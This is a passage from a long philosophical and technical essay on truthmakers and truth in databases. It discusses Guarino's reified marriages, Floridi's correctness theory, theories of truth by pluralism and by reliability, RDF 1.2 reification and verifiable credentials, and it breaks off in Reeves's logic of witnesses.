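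Reifying the marriage also clarifies how many people it involves. Suppose the old table contained both Married(Ana, Ben) and Married(Carla, Ben). These rows don't show whether there is one marriage of three people or two marriages of two, which could matter if Ana gets divorced. In the new schema, the designer has to decide how many people each marriage can have. Guarino and colleagues make the same point about service providers and their customers. A table of who subscribes to what doesn't show whether several customers can share one contract. If the table instead lists contracts, each with exactly one customer and one provider, it is clear that they can't.

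Some details belong to an event rather than to the people or the relator. In Guarino and Guizzardi's example of a job, the salary is part of the employment relationship, but the office where someone works is part of the event of working. They therefore recommend including events when designers need to describe the surroundings or the timetable. Events are also the truthmakers for purely historical relations. "Tiago was born in Brazil" is true because of a birth, which can't be inferred from any quality Tiago or Brazil has today.

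One weakness of the account of marriage is that the relator alone leaves out the law. Another couple might make and keep every promise that Ana and Ben made without being married, and Ana and Ben might break all of theirs and stay married for years. The commitments therefore have to be legal obligations that arise from a valid wedding, and whether a wedding is valid depends on the law. In practice, a registry could probably keep the tables of weddings and marriages and drop the commitment table, since the law gives most couples the same obligations. A divorce lawyer, or a couple with a marriage contract, might need all the tables.

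The larger schema doesn't guarantee truth either. When the impostor used Ana's papers, a clerk using the new tables would have recorded a wedding, a marriage and several commitments, and most of these records would have been as false as the single row they replaced. But an investigator would have a specific event to ask about, with a date and a marriage officer who might remember the bride's face.

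### Is it worth the trouble?

The rule helps designers notice things they have left out, but they can't use it to work out which truthmakers exist. Herre's *Persistence, Change, and the Integration of Objects and Processes* (2013) describes a rival system, General Formal Ontology, in which processes are the most basic things in space and time. If a footballer is shooting at the goal, the truthmaker for "the player is shooting" is a fact that depends on the process for its existence. In this system, relators are creations of the mind. A designer who followed Herre could still create a table of marriages, but would regard its rows as describing something people had constructed from a process, not a lasting bundle of commitments. In 2016 Guarino and Guizzardi treated a rose's particular redness as similar to an object, but by 2026 Guarino regarded it as a state.

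These disagreements needn't worry most designers, since the choice between an object and a state often makes little difference to the columns. But they make it harder to believe that different people looking for truthmakers will arrive at the same schema.

Guarino also accepts that some weak truthmakers are trivial. On his account, a glass is fragile because of its fragility. Adding a table of fragilities wouldn't inform a glass manufacturer unless it included something measurable, such as the force needed to break each glass. Guarino therefore distinguishes truthmaking from what philosophers call grounding, which concerns the more basic facts that explain a truth. An engineer who asks why the glass is fragile wants to know about its structure, which the weak truthmaker doesn't provide. Marriage is a better example of the method's usefulness because the relator has parts that a designer might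 otherwise overlook.

There is little evidence about whether any of this helps the people who use databases. Guarino concludes in his slides that making truthmakers explicit "certainly improves the explanatory value of ontologies", but he doesn't cite an experiment there. The papers from 2016 and 2018 rely on worked examples, and in 2018 the patterns had yet to be built into the authors' own modelling software. Guarino and Guizzardi cite a 2014 empirical study by Teixeira and colleagues of how modellers interpret relationships. They use it to support the claim that representing relationships explicitly affects how experts understand a model. The study came before their theory of weak truthmaking, so it can't have tested the rule.

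Critics found that experiments on Wand and Weber's theory sometimes gave one group a diagram with less information. Comparing the single Married table with the expanded schema would have the same flaw, because only the expanded schema contains dates. A fair test would give two groups of designers the same description of a business, and ask one group to follow the truthmaker rule and the other to use its normal methods. Researchers could then count how many later questions each group's database answered correctly and measure how long it took to build.

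## Rival accounts of truth for information systems

Guarino's truthmaker rule helps designers decide what to store, but it assumes that something in the world makes a true record true. Other philosophers and information-systems researchers have questioned that assumption or have replaced "true" with words that seem easier to apply to computer systems, such as "correct" and "reliable".

### Beer in the fridge

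Floridi (2010), in *Semantic Information and the Correctness Theory of Truth*, took a piece of information apart to see what makes it true, as an engineer might take apart a vending machine. He uses "information" only for data that are well formed, meaningful and true, and his example is the information that the beer is in the fridge. The analysis goes as follows:

1. Put the information into a sentence. It may start as a photograph of the inside of the fridge, but someone could convey the same thing by saying "The beer is in the fridge".
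2. Split the sentence into a query and a result: "Where is the beer?" and "In the fridge".
3. Fix the context, the purpose and the level of abstraction, which is how much detail the query calls for. If Mary wants to know whether the beer is still in the car, "somewhere" won't do.
4. Move all the content into the query, so that the answer can only be yes or no: "Is the beer in the fridge?" and "Yes".
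5. Ask whether "yes" is correct. It is correct if the question and answer together give an adequate model of the system they concern, which here is the fridge and its contents.
6. Ask whether the model is adequate. It is adequate if consulting the model gives the same result as opening the fridge.

The level of abstraction matters more than this example suggests. Snow, milk and teeth are all white, but whether they are the same colour depends on why someone asks. The answer may be yes for someone choosing living-room paint and no for a dentist matching a false tooth.

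Floridi explains step 5 with two terms from software engineering. Verification checks whether developers are building a product according to its specification, and validation checks whether the product does what people need. Brian Cantwell Smith's program that factored 14 into 1 and 14 would pass verification but fail validation, because its specification didn't exclude 1. Similarly, anyone who answers "yes" or "no" to the question about the beer implicitly verifies the question by accepting it as properly posed. "Is the fridge in the beer?" fails verification, so neither answer suits it. Choosing "yes" or "no" then validates the question's content by accepting or rejecting it. Verification can't show that the sentence is true, because people can give wrong answers to well-posed questions.

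Step 6 treats the model as a proxy for the fridge because Mary can consult it from her bedroom. In networking, a proxy is a computer that acts on behalf of another. The step also uses an idea from mathematics, where two routes through a diagram "commute" if they lead to the same result. Mary can consult the model or go downstairs and look. If she finds beer by both routes, they commute and "yes" is correct. If the model shows beer but the fridge is empty, they don't commute, and Floridi thinks that falsehood is nothing more than this failure.

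People can also occasionally change a system by changing its model. Floridi gives the example of a priest who names a child at a baptism. Similarly, entering Dev's name in the English land register gives him the legal title.

### Is this still correspondence?

Floridi offers his theory as an alternative to correspondence, which he thinks sometimes suggests that a single relation links a claim to the world. His theory requires access to the system both through the model and by some other route. Borrowing an example from Wittgenstein, he says that nobody could check a newspaper by buying a second copy of the same issue. He thinks this requirement lets him avoid some old objections. The question picks out a particular system before anyone answers it, so the system isn't just a shadow of the true sentence, and different truths can concern different systems. He also doesn't need negative facts,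 because people check "whales are not fish" against biology rather than against a fact about the whales' non-fishiness.

A second route is an excellent requirement for auditing records, but it concerns how to check a claim rather than what makes the claim true. If the house burned down before anyone opened the fridge, "The beer is in the fridge" would still have been either true or false. Floridi can say that Mary would have found beer if she had looked, but she would have found it only because the beer was in the fridge.

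He largely accepts this and calls the system the source of correctness. He adds that the system isn't enough alone, just as Sangiovese grapes don't make a Chianti without the winemaking process. A correspondence theorist can agree, since a marriage makes a row true only together with the table's definition.

The theory seems to depart from correspondence where Floridi allows the system to be another model, such as what someone sees on opening the fridge. Truth then becomes a comparison between what people claim and what they take to be the case. Suppose a flatmate has refilled the beer bottles with cold tea. "The beer is in the fridge" is correct if the system is what people see, but incorrect if the system is the fridge and its actual contents, because there is no beer in it. Any correspondence theorist would give the same reason. Floridi could reply that people can also drink from the bottles.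 But drinking is a better test than looking only because its result depends on what the bottles contain.

Floridi's theory seems to restate correspondence, with useful additions about detail, purpose and checking. Mingers and Standing, who adopted it in information systems, used it in that way. In *What is information?* (2018), they keep a realist correspondence view of what truth is and take from Floridi a practical test of whether a message is correct.

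His treatment of the liar paradox is less successful. He turns "This sentence is false" into "Is this sentence false?" and points out that a question can't be true or false, so the paradox fails verification. But the change alters what "this sentence" refers to. For example, "This sentence is a statement" is true, but the correct answer to "Is this sentence a statement?" is no.

### Must information be true?

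On Floridi's definition, false information is not information, just as a false friend is not a friend. One reason he gives is that information is linked to knowledge, and nobody can know something false. Another comes from a paradox in earlier work by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap. They measured a sentence's content as 1 minus its logical probability, so a sentence that rules out more possibilities has more content. A contradiction has a probability of 0 and therefore the maximum content of 1. By this measure, no entry in a civil registry could have more content than "Ana is married to Ben and is not married to Ben". Floridi's definition avoids this result because it requires information to be true, which excludes contradictions.

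It also excludes a great deal else. de Medeiros (2026), in *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited*, points out that other theories avoid the paradox by measuring how close a sentence is to the truth, without refusing to call false sentences information. He also finds a tension in the formula that Floridi's theory uses for informativeness:

informativeness = 1 − *d*²

Here *d* is a sentence's discrepancy from the most accurate and informative description of the situation. It is 0 for an exact match, 1 for a sentence that can't be false and −1 for a contradiction. Suppose 12 people came to a meeting. "Between 10 and 14 people came" is true but imprecise, and might have a discrepancy of 0.2. "Thirteen people came" is false, and might have a discrepancy of −0.2. Both sentences then have an informativeness of 0.96, though only the first is information. Floridi must therefore distinguish being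 informative from being information, and de Medeiros argues that this distinction is too unstable to support the theory.

Scarantino and Piccinini (2010) make the main objection in *Information Without Truth*. A false duck isn't a duck, but a false proposition is still a proposition. The phrase "false information" could follow either pattern, so they look at how scientists use the word "information". They argue that the main notions of information in computer science and cognitive science allow for false information. Suppose three rings of a bell mean that a bus is full, and a distracted driver rings three times when the bus is almost empty. The rings still have their conventional meaning, and passengers would ordinarily say that they had received false information.

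Signals that don't depend on convention can mislead people too. A ringing doorbell makes it more likely that someone is at the door, even when a child has rung it and run away. Scarantino and Piccinini say that the bell carries the information that a visitor is probably there, which explains why people get up to open the door. Animals also act on imperfect signals when they run from a sound that usually comes from a predator.

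Mingers and Standing defend the truth requirement with the example of a website that lists a 10:00 train to London by mistake. They would say the website has misinformed the traveller. If the train exists but has broken down, they say the data was correct and another system intervened. That is right if the entry means that the timetable includes a 10:00 train, but the entry is false if it means that a train will leave at 10:00.

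Supporters of the requirement also disagree about lucky truths. Floridi says that someone who reads the right time off a stopped watch has the information but doesn't know the time. Mingers and Standing think that information depends on what caused the sign, so they say that a broken petrol gauge transmits no information even if its reading happens to be right.

For people who run databases, this is mostly a dispute about the word "information". Both sides agree that the entry for a non-existent train is false. But under Floridi's usage, nobody could tell how much information a system held without first finding out which of its records were true. A neutral word such as "record", with "true" added where it applies, avoids this problem.

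### Different standards for different claims

Truth may not have a single definition. Mingers and Standing (2017), in *A Framework for Validating IS Research Based on a Pluralist Account*, borrow the philosopher Douglas Edwards's comparison of truth with winning. Players win at chess by checkmate and at tennis by taking sets, yet winning is in some sense the same thing in both. Pluralists think truth is similarly "one and many". It might consist in correspondence for claims about physical things and in coherence for mathematics.

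Mingers and Standing combine this idea with the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between internal and external correctness. Something is internally correct if it follows the standards for its kind, and externally correct if it gets the right result. A golfer may swing perfectly and see the wind carry the ball away, or swing badly and get lucky. A hacker's login to someone else's account is externally correct but not internally correct. Mingers and Standing also call internal correctness "verification" and external correctness "validation". Their verification is broader than Floridi's because it includes whether a person has good evidence for a claim.

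The framework treats a sensor reading, a theorem and a report of an experience differently:

| Claim | Internal correctness | External correctness | Standard of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cold store 2 was at 4 °C at 09:00" | A technician calibrated the sensor, and staff followed the procedure | The store was at 4 °C | Correspondence |
| "The sum of two odd numbers is even" | Each step of the proof follows the rules | The proof establishes the result | Coherence with the axioms of arithmetic |
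| "The alarms frightened me", from a night worker | The interviewer recorded her account carefully and consistently | She recognises the account as authentic | Correspondence with her experience, and consensus about authenticity |

The framework suits the sensor reading well because it separates imprecision from inaccuracy. A sensor that shows 4.0 °C every minute in a store at 7 °C is precise but inaccurate, and repeating the reading tests only its precision.

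Coherence is a more natural standard for the theorem, since nobody tests it by counting objects. But coherence with the axioms has to mean more than not contradicting them, because some sentences and their negations are both consistent with the same axioms. If it means following from the axioms, then some arithmetical sentences are neither true nor false, because Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could list leaves some sentences neither provable nor refutable. Most mathematicians would still say that each of these sentences is true or false. Mingers and Standing provide a simpler test case when they give "two is the only prime number" as an example of a truth. The sentence is false, because 3 is also prime, and they presumably left out the word "even".

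The worker's report that the alarms frightened her is a harder case. Mingers (2005), in *Information, Knowledge and Truth*, says that claims based on personal experience ultimately depend on the speaker's sincerity, though letters, photographs or other people may corroborate them. Her sincerity is good evidence that the alarms frightened her, especially if she says so at the time. But a year later she might sincerely misremember which night it was, or confuse fear with annoyance. Her report would then be sincere but false, so sincerity alone can't make a report true.

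Many of the framework's standards seem to work this way, as tests of truth rather than definitions of it. Mingers and Standing separate what truth is from how to justify a theory, and say that the practical part of their paper concerns justification. The framework is sensible as advice about evidence, except where it relies on belief. For example, they suggest that one could regard a simulation's credibility with its users as the ultimate form of external correctness, but the Post Office found Horizon's accounts credible for years even though they were false.

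Pluralism about truth itself also has trouble with mixed reasoning. A program might take readings of 3, 4 and 8 °C, calculate an average of 5 °C, and conclude that the store was too warm. If the readings are true by correspondence and the arithmetic is true by coherence, pluralists need to say which kind of truth the conclusion has. They can answer that it has the general kind, but they then need to explain what that is.

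Mingers and Standing also describe the philosopher Terence Horgan's view, which avoids this difficulty. He thinks truth is always correspondence, but that it can depend more or less on the conventions of a subject. For example, whether a claim about Amazon's yearly revenue is true depends on accounting rules as well as on what customers paid. This seems a better model for most databases, because they contain many categories, such as "revenue", that people have defined.

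### Truth as reliability

On a coherence theory of truth, a claim is true if it fits with a suitable set of other claims. The theory appeals to people who accept the old objection to correspondence that nobody can compare a claim directly with reality. Russell objected that a claim and its negation can each be consistent with the same theory. Schlechta (*A Reliability Theory of Truth*, 2018) answers that consistency was the wrong requirement and replaces it with reliability.

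In his theory, people, thermometers, telephone lines and even scientific theories are "agents" that send messages. Every agent and message has a reliability between −1 and 1. Suppose that three witnesses have measured an object:

- one had a metre rule and says 120 cm, but is a known crackpot;
- one used his thumb and says 90 cm;
- one had an old, twisted metre rule and says 101 cm.

Experience has shown that even a twisted ruler measures length better than a thumb, so the best estimate is 101 cm. Schlechta doesn't doubt that the object has a real length, but he thinks it is irrelevant because nobody can know it.

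The reliabilities change as messages arrive. In another of his examples, two people at a Siberian weather station report the temperature over noisy telephone lines. If their reports agree, the reliability of both reports increases, and if they disagree, it decreases. The reliabilities of the people and the lines change too. Suppose one observer has a reliability of 0.6 and her line 0.8. Schlechta limits a chain to the reliability of its weakest link, so her report gets at most 0.6. If a conflict later reduces the report's reliability to 0.3, one can halve the other two, to 0.3 for the observer and 0.4 for the line. The reliability of an agent with a long record changes more slowly, and messages keep their history so that two agents can't endlessly raise their scores by praising each other.

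The method resembles truth-discovery algorithms, but Schlechta offers it as a theory of truth. He calls statements above a chosen level of reliability "relative truth". Records that agree but are all wrong are therefore a serious test of the theory. Suppose cold store 2 is at 7 °C, but a technician has calibrated its three sensors against the same faulty thermometer, so all of them show 4 °C. Staff copy the figure into a log, and a clerk copies it from there onto a delivery note. An inspector nobody knows then measures 7 °C with a good thermometer.

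The sensors' agreement raises their reliability scores. The inspector's reading conflicts with theirs, and because his score starts lower, Schlechta suggests that it should perhaps fall further. "The store is at 4 °C" is then a relative truth, and the inspector, the only accurate source, has lost credibility. The message history could show that the log and the delivery note are copies. It would show the shared calibration only if somebody had recorded it, and even then it wouldn't show that the correct temperature was 7 °C.

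He can reply that more evidence will arrive as milk spoils, customers complain and the sensors' scores fall. That would probably happen, but it would happen because the store was too warm. The theory also implies that "Store 2 was at 4 °C on Monday" could be relatively true on Tuesday and not on Friday, although nothing about Monday had changed. It makes more sense to say that the claim was false all along and that people found this out on Friday.

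Schlechta himself seems to rely on an ordinary notion of truth. He describes someone who keeps the door closed because he thinks a lion is outside, when the animal is a tiger. Schlechta says "A lion is outside" is false, though "sufficiently true". It is false because the animal is a tiger, however reliable the source was. He also admits that our theories may be moving away from the truth without our knowing it, which would be impossible if truth were just reliability. His account works better as a theory of when to believe a message than as a theory of truth.

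### One temperature record

The accounts differ on what is wrong with the cold store's 4 °C record, and on how someone would discover it:

| Account | What counts as an error | How someone would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The store was not at 4 °C | By any good evidence about the store, since the definition doesn't specify a method |
| Floridi | Consulting the record and examining the store give different results, at the stated level of detail | By reaching the store another way, such as with a separately calibrated thermometer |
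| Mingers and Standing | Externally, the store was not at 4 °C; internally, the technician calibrated the sensors badly | By measuring the store again and auditing the calibration |
| Schlechta | More reliable messages contradict the record | By collecting more messages and adjusting their sources' scores |

Suppose the store really was at 4 °C, but the sensor had been stuck on that figure for a week. The record is true on the correspondence theory and correct on Floridi's. The pluralist framework is more helpful because it counts the record as externally correct but internally faulty. A food inspector should care about the internal fault, since the next reading will probably be wrong.

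Small errors raise a further problem, such as whether "4 °C" is true if the store was at 4.3 °C. Mingers and Standing accept that correctness is always relative to some limit of precision. They would count "about 10:00" as correct for a train that leaves between 9:50 and 10:10, but not for one that leaves at 10:30. In April 2026, de Medeiros proposed, as a direction for future work, developing the theory of information around "graded adequacy and contextual fitness", so that a record could be more or less adequate for a particular use. He also argued that it can be unclear what a description refers to, which makes it hard to measure how far a sentence is from the truth. For example, "the temperature of the store" is unclear if the air is at 7 °C by the door and 4 °C at the back.

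A graded theory would also have to explain how closeness to the truth relates to fitness for use. Suppose staff must discard vaccines stored above 8 °C. If a fridge is at 8.1 °C and the recorded reading is 7.9 °C, the error is only 0.2 degrees, but staff would keep vaccines they should discard. A reading of 4 °C in a fridge at 7 °C is wrong by 3 degrees but would do no harm that day.

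## Stating a claim without asserting it: RDF 1.2, credentials and provenance

An inspector who doubts the cold store's log may want to record that a technician claimed a temperature of 4 °C, without asserting it herself. In English she can put "the technician says that" in front of the sentence. This was much harder in RDF, the web's standard format for simple statements, because writing a statement in the ordinary way also asserted it.

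RDF expresses data as triples, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. "Alice's family name is Liddell" might become:

```
:Alice :familyName "Liddell" .
```

Here `:Alice` abbreviates a web identifier that stands for a person, `:familyName` stands for a relation, and "Liddell" is a string of letters. A set of triples is a graph, and anyone who asserts a graph claims that all its triples are true.

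Suppose a publisher knows only that Bob claims that Alice's family name is Liddell. Writing the triple above would assert the name, and the older versions of RDF had no way to put a whole triple inside another one. They did offer a workaround, in which the publisher invents an item for the statement and describes its parts:

```
:s rdf:type rdf:Statement .
:s rdf:subject :Alice .
:s rdf:predicate :familyName .
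:s rdf:object "Liddell" .
:s :claimedBy :Bob .
```

These five triples don't assert Alice's name, but few people liked this method. Seaborne (2024) listed some of the reasons. The triples can end up in different parts of a document, one of them may be missing, or the statement may have two subjects. If the fourth line is missing, nobody can tell which name Bob claimed. The abstract of a 2026 talk, *RDF 1.2 Status Report*, adds that the semantics of this method "were never properly defined", so the formal rules didn't connect `:s` with any proposition about Alice.

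Publishers could also put the triple in a separate "named graph" and describe that graph. But people already used named graphs for many purposes, each with its own conventions, and according to minutes from W3C (2025), the group revising RDF didn't want to take them over for a single purpose.

### Mentioning a triple

W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) separates what a triple expresses from the act of asserting it. Every triple denotes a proposition, and to assert the triple is to claim that the proposition is true. A triple term is a triple used as the object of another triple, which lets a writer mention the proposition without asserting it. A reifier is an item linked to a triple term by the predicate `rdf:reifies`, and it can stand for a claim, a belief or an event connected with the proposition.

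The standard uses the example of Alice's name. In Turtle, a common way of writing RDF as text, the unasserted form could look like this:

```
:r rdf:reifies <<( :Alice :familyName "Liddell" )>> .
:r :claimedBy :Bob .
```

The asserted form has one more line:

```
:Alice :familyName "Liddell" .
:r rdf:reifies <<( :Alice :familyName "Liddell" )>> .
:r :claimedBy :Bob .
```

In the first form, the publisher takes no position on Alice's name but still asserts that Bob made the claim. If Bob never mentioned Alice, the line about him is false. Something Bob said or wrote would make it true, whatever Alice's name is.

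Turtle also has shorthand for both forms, which Champin, Franconi and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation of triple terms and reification*, explain:

```
<< :Alice :familyName "Liddell" >> :claimedBy :Bob .
:Alice :familyName "Liddell" {| :claimedBy :Bob |} .
```

The first line leaves Alice's name unasserted and the second asserts it. Both are valid, so a syntax checker won't catch the mistake if a programmer picks the wrong brackets.

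One proposition can have several reifiers. Champin and colleagues give the example of Elizabeth Taylor and Richard Burton, who were married from 1964 to 1974 and again from 1975 to 1976. Like one of Codd's tables, a graph can't contain "Liz married Richard" twice, but it can contain two reifiers of that triple, each with its own dates. A single reifier can also reify several propositions, although this was controversial in the working group, partly because it makes reifiers very similar to named graphs.

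### The formal semantics

W3C's *RDF 1.2 Semantics* (2026) defines truth much as Tarski's structures do. An interpretation includes a set of things, called resources, and assigns each property a set of pairs of resources. The triple "*s p o*" is true in the interpretation if the pair of resources that *s* and *o* stand for is in the set for *p*. RDF 1.2 adds a map that gives each combination of subject, property and object its own proposition, which is also a resource.

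An interpretation for the Alice example could include the following:

| Part of the interpretation | Contents |
|---|---|
| Resources | Alice, Bob, "Liddell", Bob's claim *r*, the proposition *p* |
| Pairs for `:familyName` | none |
| Pairs for `:claimedBy` | (*r*, Bob) |
| Pairs for `rdf:reifies` | (*r*, *p*) |
| Map to propositions | (Alice, family name, "Liddell") goes to *p* |

Both lines of the unasserted form are true here, but the triple about Alice's name is false because the set for `:familyName` is empty. One graph entails another only if every interpretation that makes the first true makes the second true, so the unasserted form does not entail that Alice's name is Liddell. Adding the pair (Alice, "Liddell") makes the asserted form true as well. (The full interpretation would be infinite, since there are also propositions about *p*, propositions about those, and so on.)

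The map applies to things, not their names, a property the standard calls transparency. Suppose Alice is also the tenant of flat 22, and a graph includes a statement that `:Tenant22` and `:Alice` are the same person. A program that understands identity statements can conclude that Bob claims the tenant's family name is Liddell. Bob may not know who lives in flat 22, and might deny this if asked. Transparency is right for marriages, since Liz's husband is the same man under any name, but it can distort reports of what people believe. A publisher who needs Bob's own words should store them as quoted text.

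The semantics also unusually defines a fact as a proposition that holds in an interpretation. This is the first of the three views of facts that philosophers distinguish, on which a fact is simply a true truthbearer. So the formal theory doesn't contain separate items that make propositions true. It doesn't show which graphs are true of the world either. In its most basic version, every graph is true in some interpretation, even a graph stating that the moon is made of cheese. The semantics does specify which conclusions preserve truth, and its editors warn that other steps may introduce falsehoods into true data.

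Some interpretations contain propositions that refer to themselves, such as the editors' example, "the barber denies this very proposition". The editors argue that this creates no formal liar paradox because RDF's notion of a proposition is very weak, and they say that banning such interpretations wouldn't change which conclusions follow. If a publisher invented a predicate `:isFalse`, RDF's semantics would interpret it like any other predicate, as a set of pairs.

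RDF 1.2 is not yet a finished standard. Lassila (2026) announced in April that, after more than three years of work, the documents on concepts and semantics had become Candidate Recommendations, the stage at which W3C asks developers to try out a specification. The semantics document cannot leave that stage until at least two independent implementations pass every test. The *RDF and SPARQL Working Group* (2026) minutes of 13 August show members setting up a place to collect implementation reports and sorting through issues to settle before candidate status, apparently for the remaining documents.

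### Is a reifier a truthmaker?

Champin and colleagues describe a proposition as a truth-bearer and a reifier as a truth-maker. Enrico Franconi, an editor of the semantics, had brought this vocabulary to the working group. In January 2024 he recommended Guarino, Sales and Guizzardi's paper on truthmaking patterns to a colleague. By May, Franconi (2024) was explaining that a reifier's existence "supports the truth" of the proposition it reifies. For example, a particular wedding supports the truth of both the proposition that one person married another and the proposition that someone married in a certain place.

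The description suits weddings, but the same tutorial uses reifiers for beliefs. In one example Paul believes that Liz and Richard married in 1955. If every reifier is a truthmaker, his mistake changes the past:

1. Paul's belief is a reifier of the proposition that Liz and Richard married in 1955.
2. Every reifier is a truthmaker for the proposition it reifies.
3. If a proposition has a truthmaker, it is true.
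4. So Liz and Richard married in 1955.

We have to reject step 2. Rejecting necessitation wouldn't help, because even philosophers who reject it think that what a truthmaker makes true is true. Paul's belief may well support the proposition as evidence, but "supports" is weaker than "makes", and evidence that two people are married doesn't make them married.

The usage could be defended by saying that Paul's belief makes the proposition true in the context of his beliefs. The truth of some sentences does depend on context. "Liz is married to Richard" is true only at certain dates, but with the date included, "Liz was married to Richard in 1965" is simply true, and the marriage makes it true. Including Paul's belief in the same way gives "Paul believes that Liz and Richard married in 1955". This is also simply true, but it is a different proposition, about Paul, and its truthmaker is his belief.

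Disbelief causes more trouble. If Sue rejects what Paul believes, her disbelief can be a reifier of the same proposition. Treating every reifier as a truthmaker in its own context would then make the proposition true in the context of her disbelief, the opposite of what she thinks. The phrase "true in the context of" also becomes trivial when the context is a database. Adding a triple to a graph makes it "true in the context of the graph", but only in the way that the forged South African marriages were true in the register's own model.

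As soon as Franconi recommended the paper, working group member Niklas Lindström raised a related doubt. In *Re: Consolidating triple/edges* (Lindström, 2024), he suggested that "truth-maker" might be too strong, and asked whether describing something as a truthmaker states that it exists and so commits the publisher to what follows from it. The formal semantics commits the publisher to very little. A graph that describes `:w1` as a wedding and reifies "Liz married Richard" doesn't entail that Liz married Richard.

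The standard itself avoids the word. It lists statements, beliefs, situations and events among the things a reifier may stand for, and calls the meaning of `rdf:reifies` "deliberately generic". This seems the better description, since a reifier's existence tells us different things in different cases:

| What the reifier stands for | Proposition | Does its existence make the proposition true? |
|---|---|---|
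| A valid wedding | Liz married Richard | Yes |
| Bob's claim | Alice's family name is Liddell | No |
| Sue's disbelief | Liz and Richard married in 1955 | No |
| A clerk's entry in a marriage register | Ana is married to Ben | No, though it may be evidence |
| A registrar's entry in the English land register | Dev has the legal title to the house | Yes, under the law, until somebody changes the register |

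A drawback of the generic wording is that a program can't determine whether a reifier stands for an event, such as a wedding, or a claim, such as a rumour. Lörtsch quotes a participant who objected that none of the documents described what a reifying triple means, and who therefore would not agree to advance them to candidate status. Patel-Schneider (2025), another editor of the semantics, thinks the intended meaning of `rdf:reifies` belongs outside the formal rules. He points out that any property could serve the same role under those rules, and he counts this as an advantage because people can define other properties with stronger or weaker meanings.

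Both have a point, and a designer can meet the objection by following Patel-Schneider's suggestion. She could define `:makesTrue` for weddings and `:hasContent` for beliefs, and declare both to be special cases of `rdf:reifies`. A general search would still find every reifier, while a program that needed truthmakers could ignore the beliefs. For the program to infer from the wedding that Liz married Richard, she would have to add a rule.

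### Provenance

Provenance is information about where data came from and what has happened to it since. Reifiers suit it well because they separate a thing's history from the history of records about it. In another of Champin and colleagues' examples, a wedding takes place in 1975, a registry stores a triple about the couple in 2006, and someone prints a certificate in 2020. Using separate reifiers for the stored triple and the certificate makes it clear which event each date refers to.

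A provenance statement can also be false, so people may want to record its provenance as well. RDF 1.2 allows this because a triple term can contain another triple term. Champin and colleagues give the example of an invalidated laboratory result, in which a further reifier attributes the original reifying triple to a particular technician. Any number of layers can be added, but the outermost triples are always asserted without provenance of their own, and a triple that names the technician does not prove that she had anything to do with the result.

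### An authentic diploma that is false

A digital signature can provide some of the missing proof. The issuer of a document uses a secret number, its private key, to compute the signature, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the signature, and the check fails if even a single character of the document has changed. A successful check shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the signer was right or sincere, or that the issuer was still the only one who had the key.

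*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025) is W3C's standard for signed claims, such as digital driving licences and diplomas. An issuer makes claims about a subject, a holder keeps the credential, and a verifier checks it. The standard defines verification as checking that the credential is an authentic and current statement of its issuer, and says that verifying it "does not imply evaluation of the truth" of its claims. Before relying on a claim, the verifier must also validate it by checking that it meets the verifier's own requirements for a particular use.

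Suppose Carla takes a structural engineering exam with a pass mark of 40. She scores 26, but a clerk types 62. The university signs a digital diploma stating that she scored 62, and Carla sends it to an employer who wants at least 60.

| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Does the diploma follow the standard? | Yes |
| Signature | Did the university's key sign exactly these claims? | Yes |
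| Status | Is the diploma current and unrevoked? | Yes |
| Validation | Is the mark at least 60, from a university the employer trusts? | Yes |
| Marked examination paper | Did Carla score 62? | No |

The first three checks make up verification. The diploma passes all three, and validation too, because the mistake happened before anyone signed it. If the university finds the error in May and revokes the diploma, the status check will fail from then on, but the claim was already false in April. If Ben really scored 62 and one character of his diploma file gets damaged, the signature check fails even though the claim about him is true.

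The diploma may also contain a claim that is true despite the clerk's mistake. Awarding a degree creates a status, so if the university has formally awarded Carla a degree, she may hold it until the university revokes it. "Carla holds a degree in engineering" would then be true while "Carla scored 62" is false, even though the same signature covers both. An employer concerned about her engineering competence should care more about the score.

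Signatures are still valuable because they stop Carla from changing 26 to 62 herself and stop a fraudster from forging a university's diploma without its key. But the signature is direct evidence only that the university made a statement. In RDF 1.2 terms, it supports the triple that attributes the claim to the university, and it supports the claim itself only as far as the university can be trusted about examination marks. An employer who copies "Carla scored 62" into the staff database as an ordinary triple asserts it in the firm's name and may lose track of who said it. Storing the claim as a triple term, with a reifier linked to the university and the diploma, would avoid both problems.

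### Reeves's logic of witnesses

A verifier often has to combine several claims, each with its own evidence. Reeves (2023), in *A Logic for Veracity*, proposes a formal logic that tracks the evidence at every step. By "veracity" he means an assurance that information has stayed the same. He sets truth aside because he thinks it requires either an authority or an objective reality that people can always reach and measure their information against. Nobody can make that comparison when the source has been lost.

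This is a good reason to study something other than truth, but it isn't an objection to the correspondence theory. Like the claim about the beer in Floridi's fridge, a claim about Carla's score would be true or false even if a fire destroyed the evidence.

Reeves starts with claims that somebody has just made about something in front of them. For example, a worker prints a bar code and sticks it on a part. The claim that this code identifies this part has had no time to change, so he treats its veracity as immediate. The evidence for a claim is its "witness", which may include who made the link, where, when and how. He writes *a* ∈ *A* for "claim *A* has witness *a*". The rules for "and" (∧) are:

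- from *a* ∈ *A* and *b* ∈ *B*, infer (*a*, *b*) ∈ *A* ∧ *B*;
- from (*a*, *b*) ∈ *A* ∧ *B*, infer *a* ∈ *A*, and also *b* ∈ *B*.

For "or" (∨), it would be simplest to let a witness for *A* serve unchanged as a witness for *A* ∨ *B*. Reeves rejects this because it loses the information about which of the two claims the evidence was for. He adds a tag instead, *i* for the left-hand claim and *j* for the right-hand one:

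- from *a* ∈ *A*, infer *i*(*a*) ∈ *A* ∨ *B*;
- from *b* ∈ *B*, infer *j*(*b*) ∈ *A* ∨ *B*;
- from *i*(*a*) ∈ *A* ∨ *B*, infer *a* ∈ *A*, and from *j*(*b*) ∈ *A* ∨ *B*, infer *b* ∈ *B*.

Suppose a shop accepts a crate of apples if it came from orchard 4 and a laboratory found no pesticide, or if an inspector has certified it as organic. Call these claims *A*, *B* and *C*. Dev, who picked the apples, has written a note, *a*, and the laboratory has written a report, *b*. The shop reasons as follows:

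1. *a* ∈ *A* and *b* ∈ *B*.
2. So (*a*, *b*) ∈ *A* ∧ *B*.
3. So *i*((*a*, *b*)) ∈ (*A* ∧ *B*) ∨ *C*, and the shop accepts the crate.

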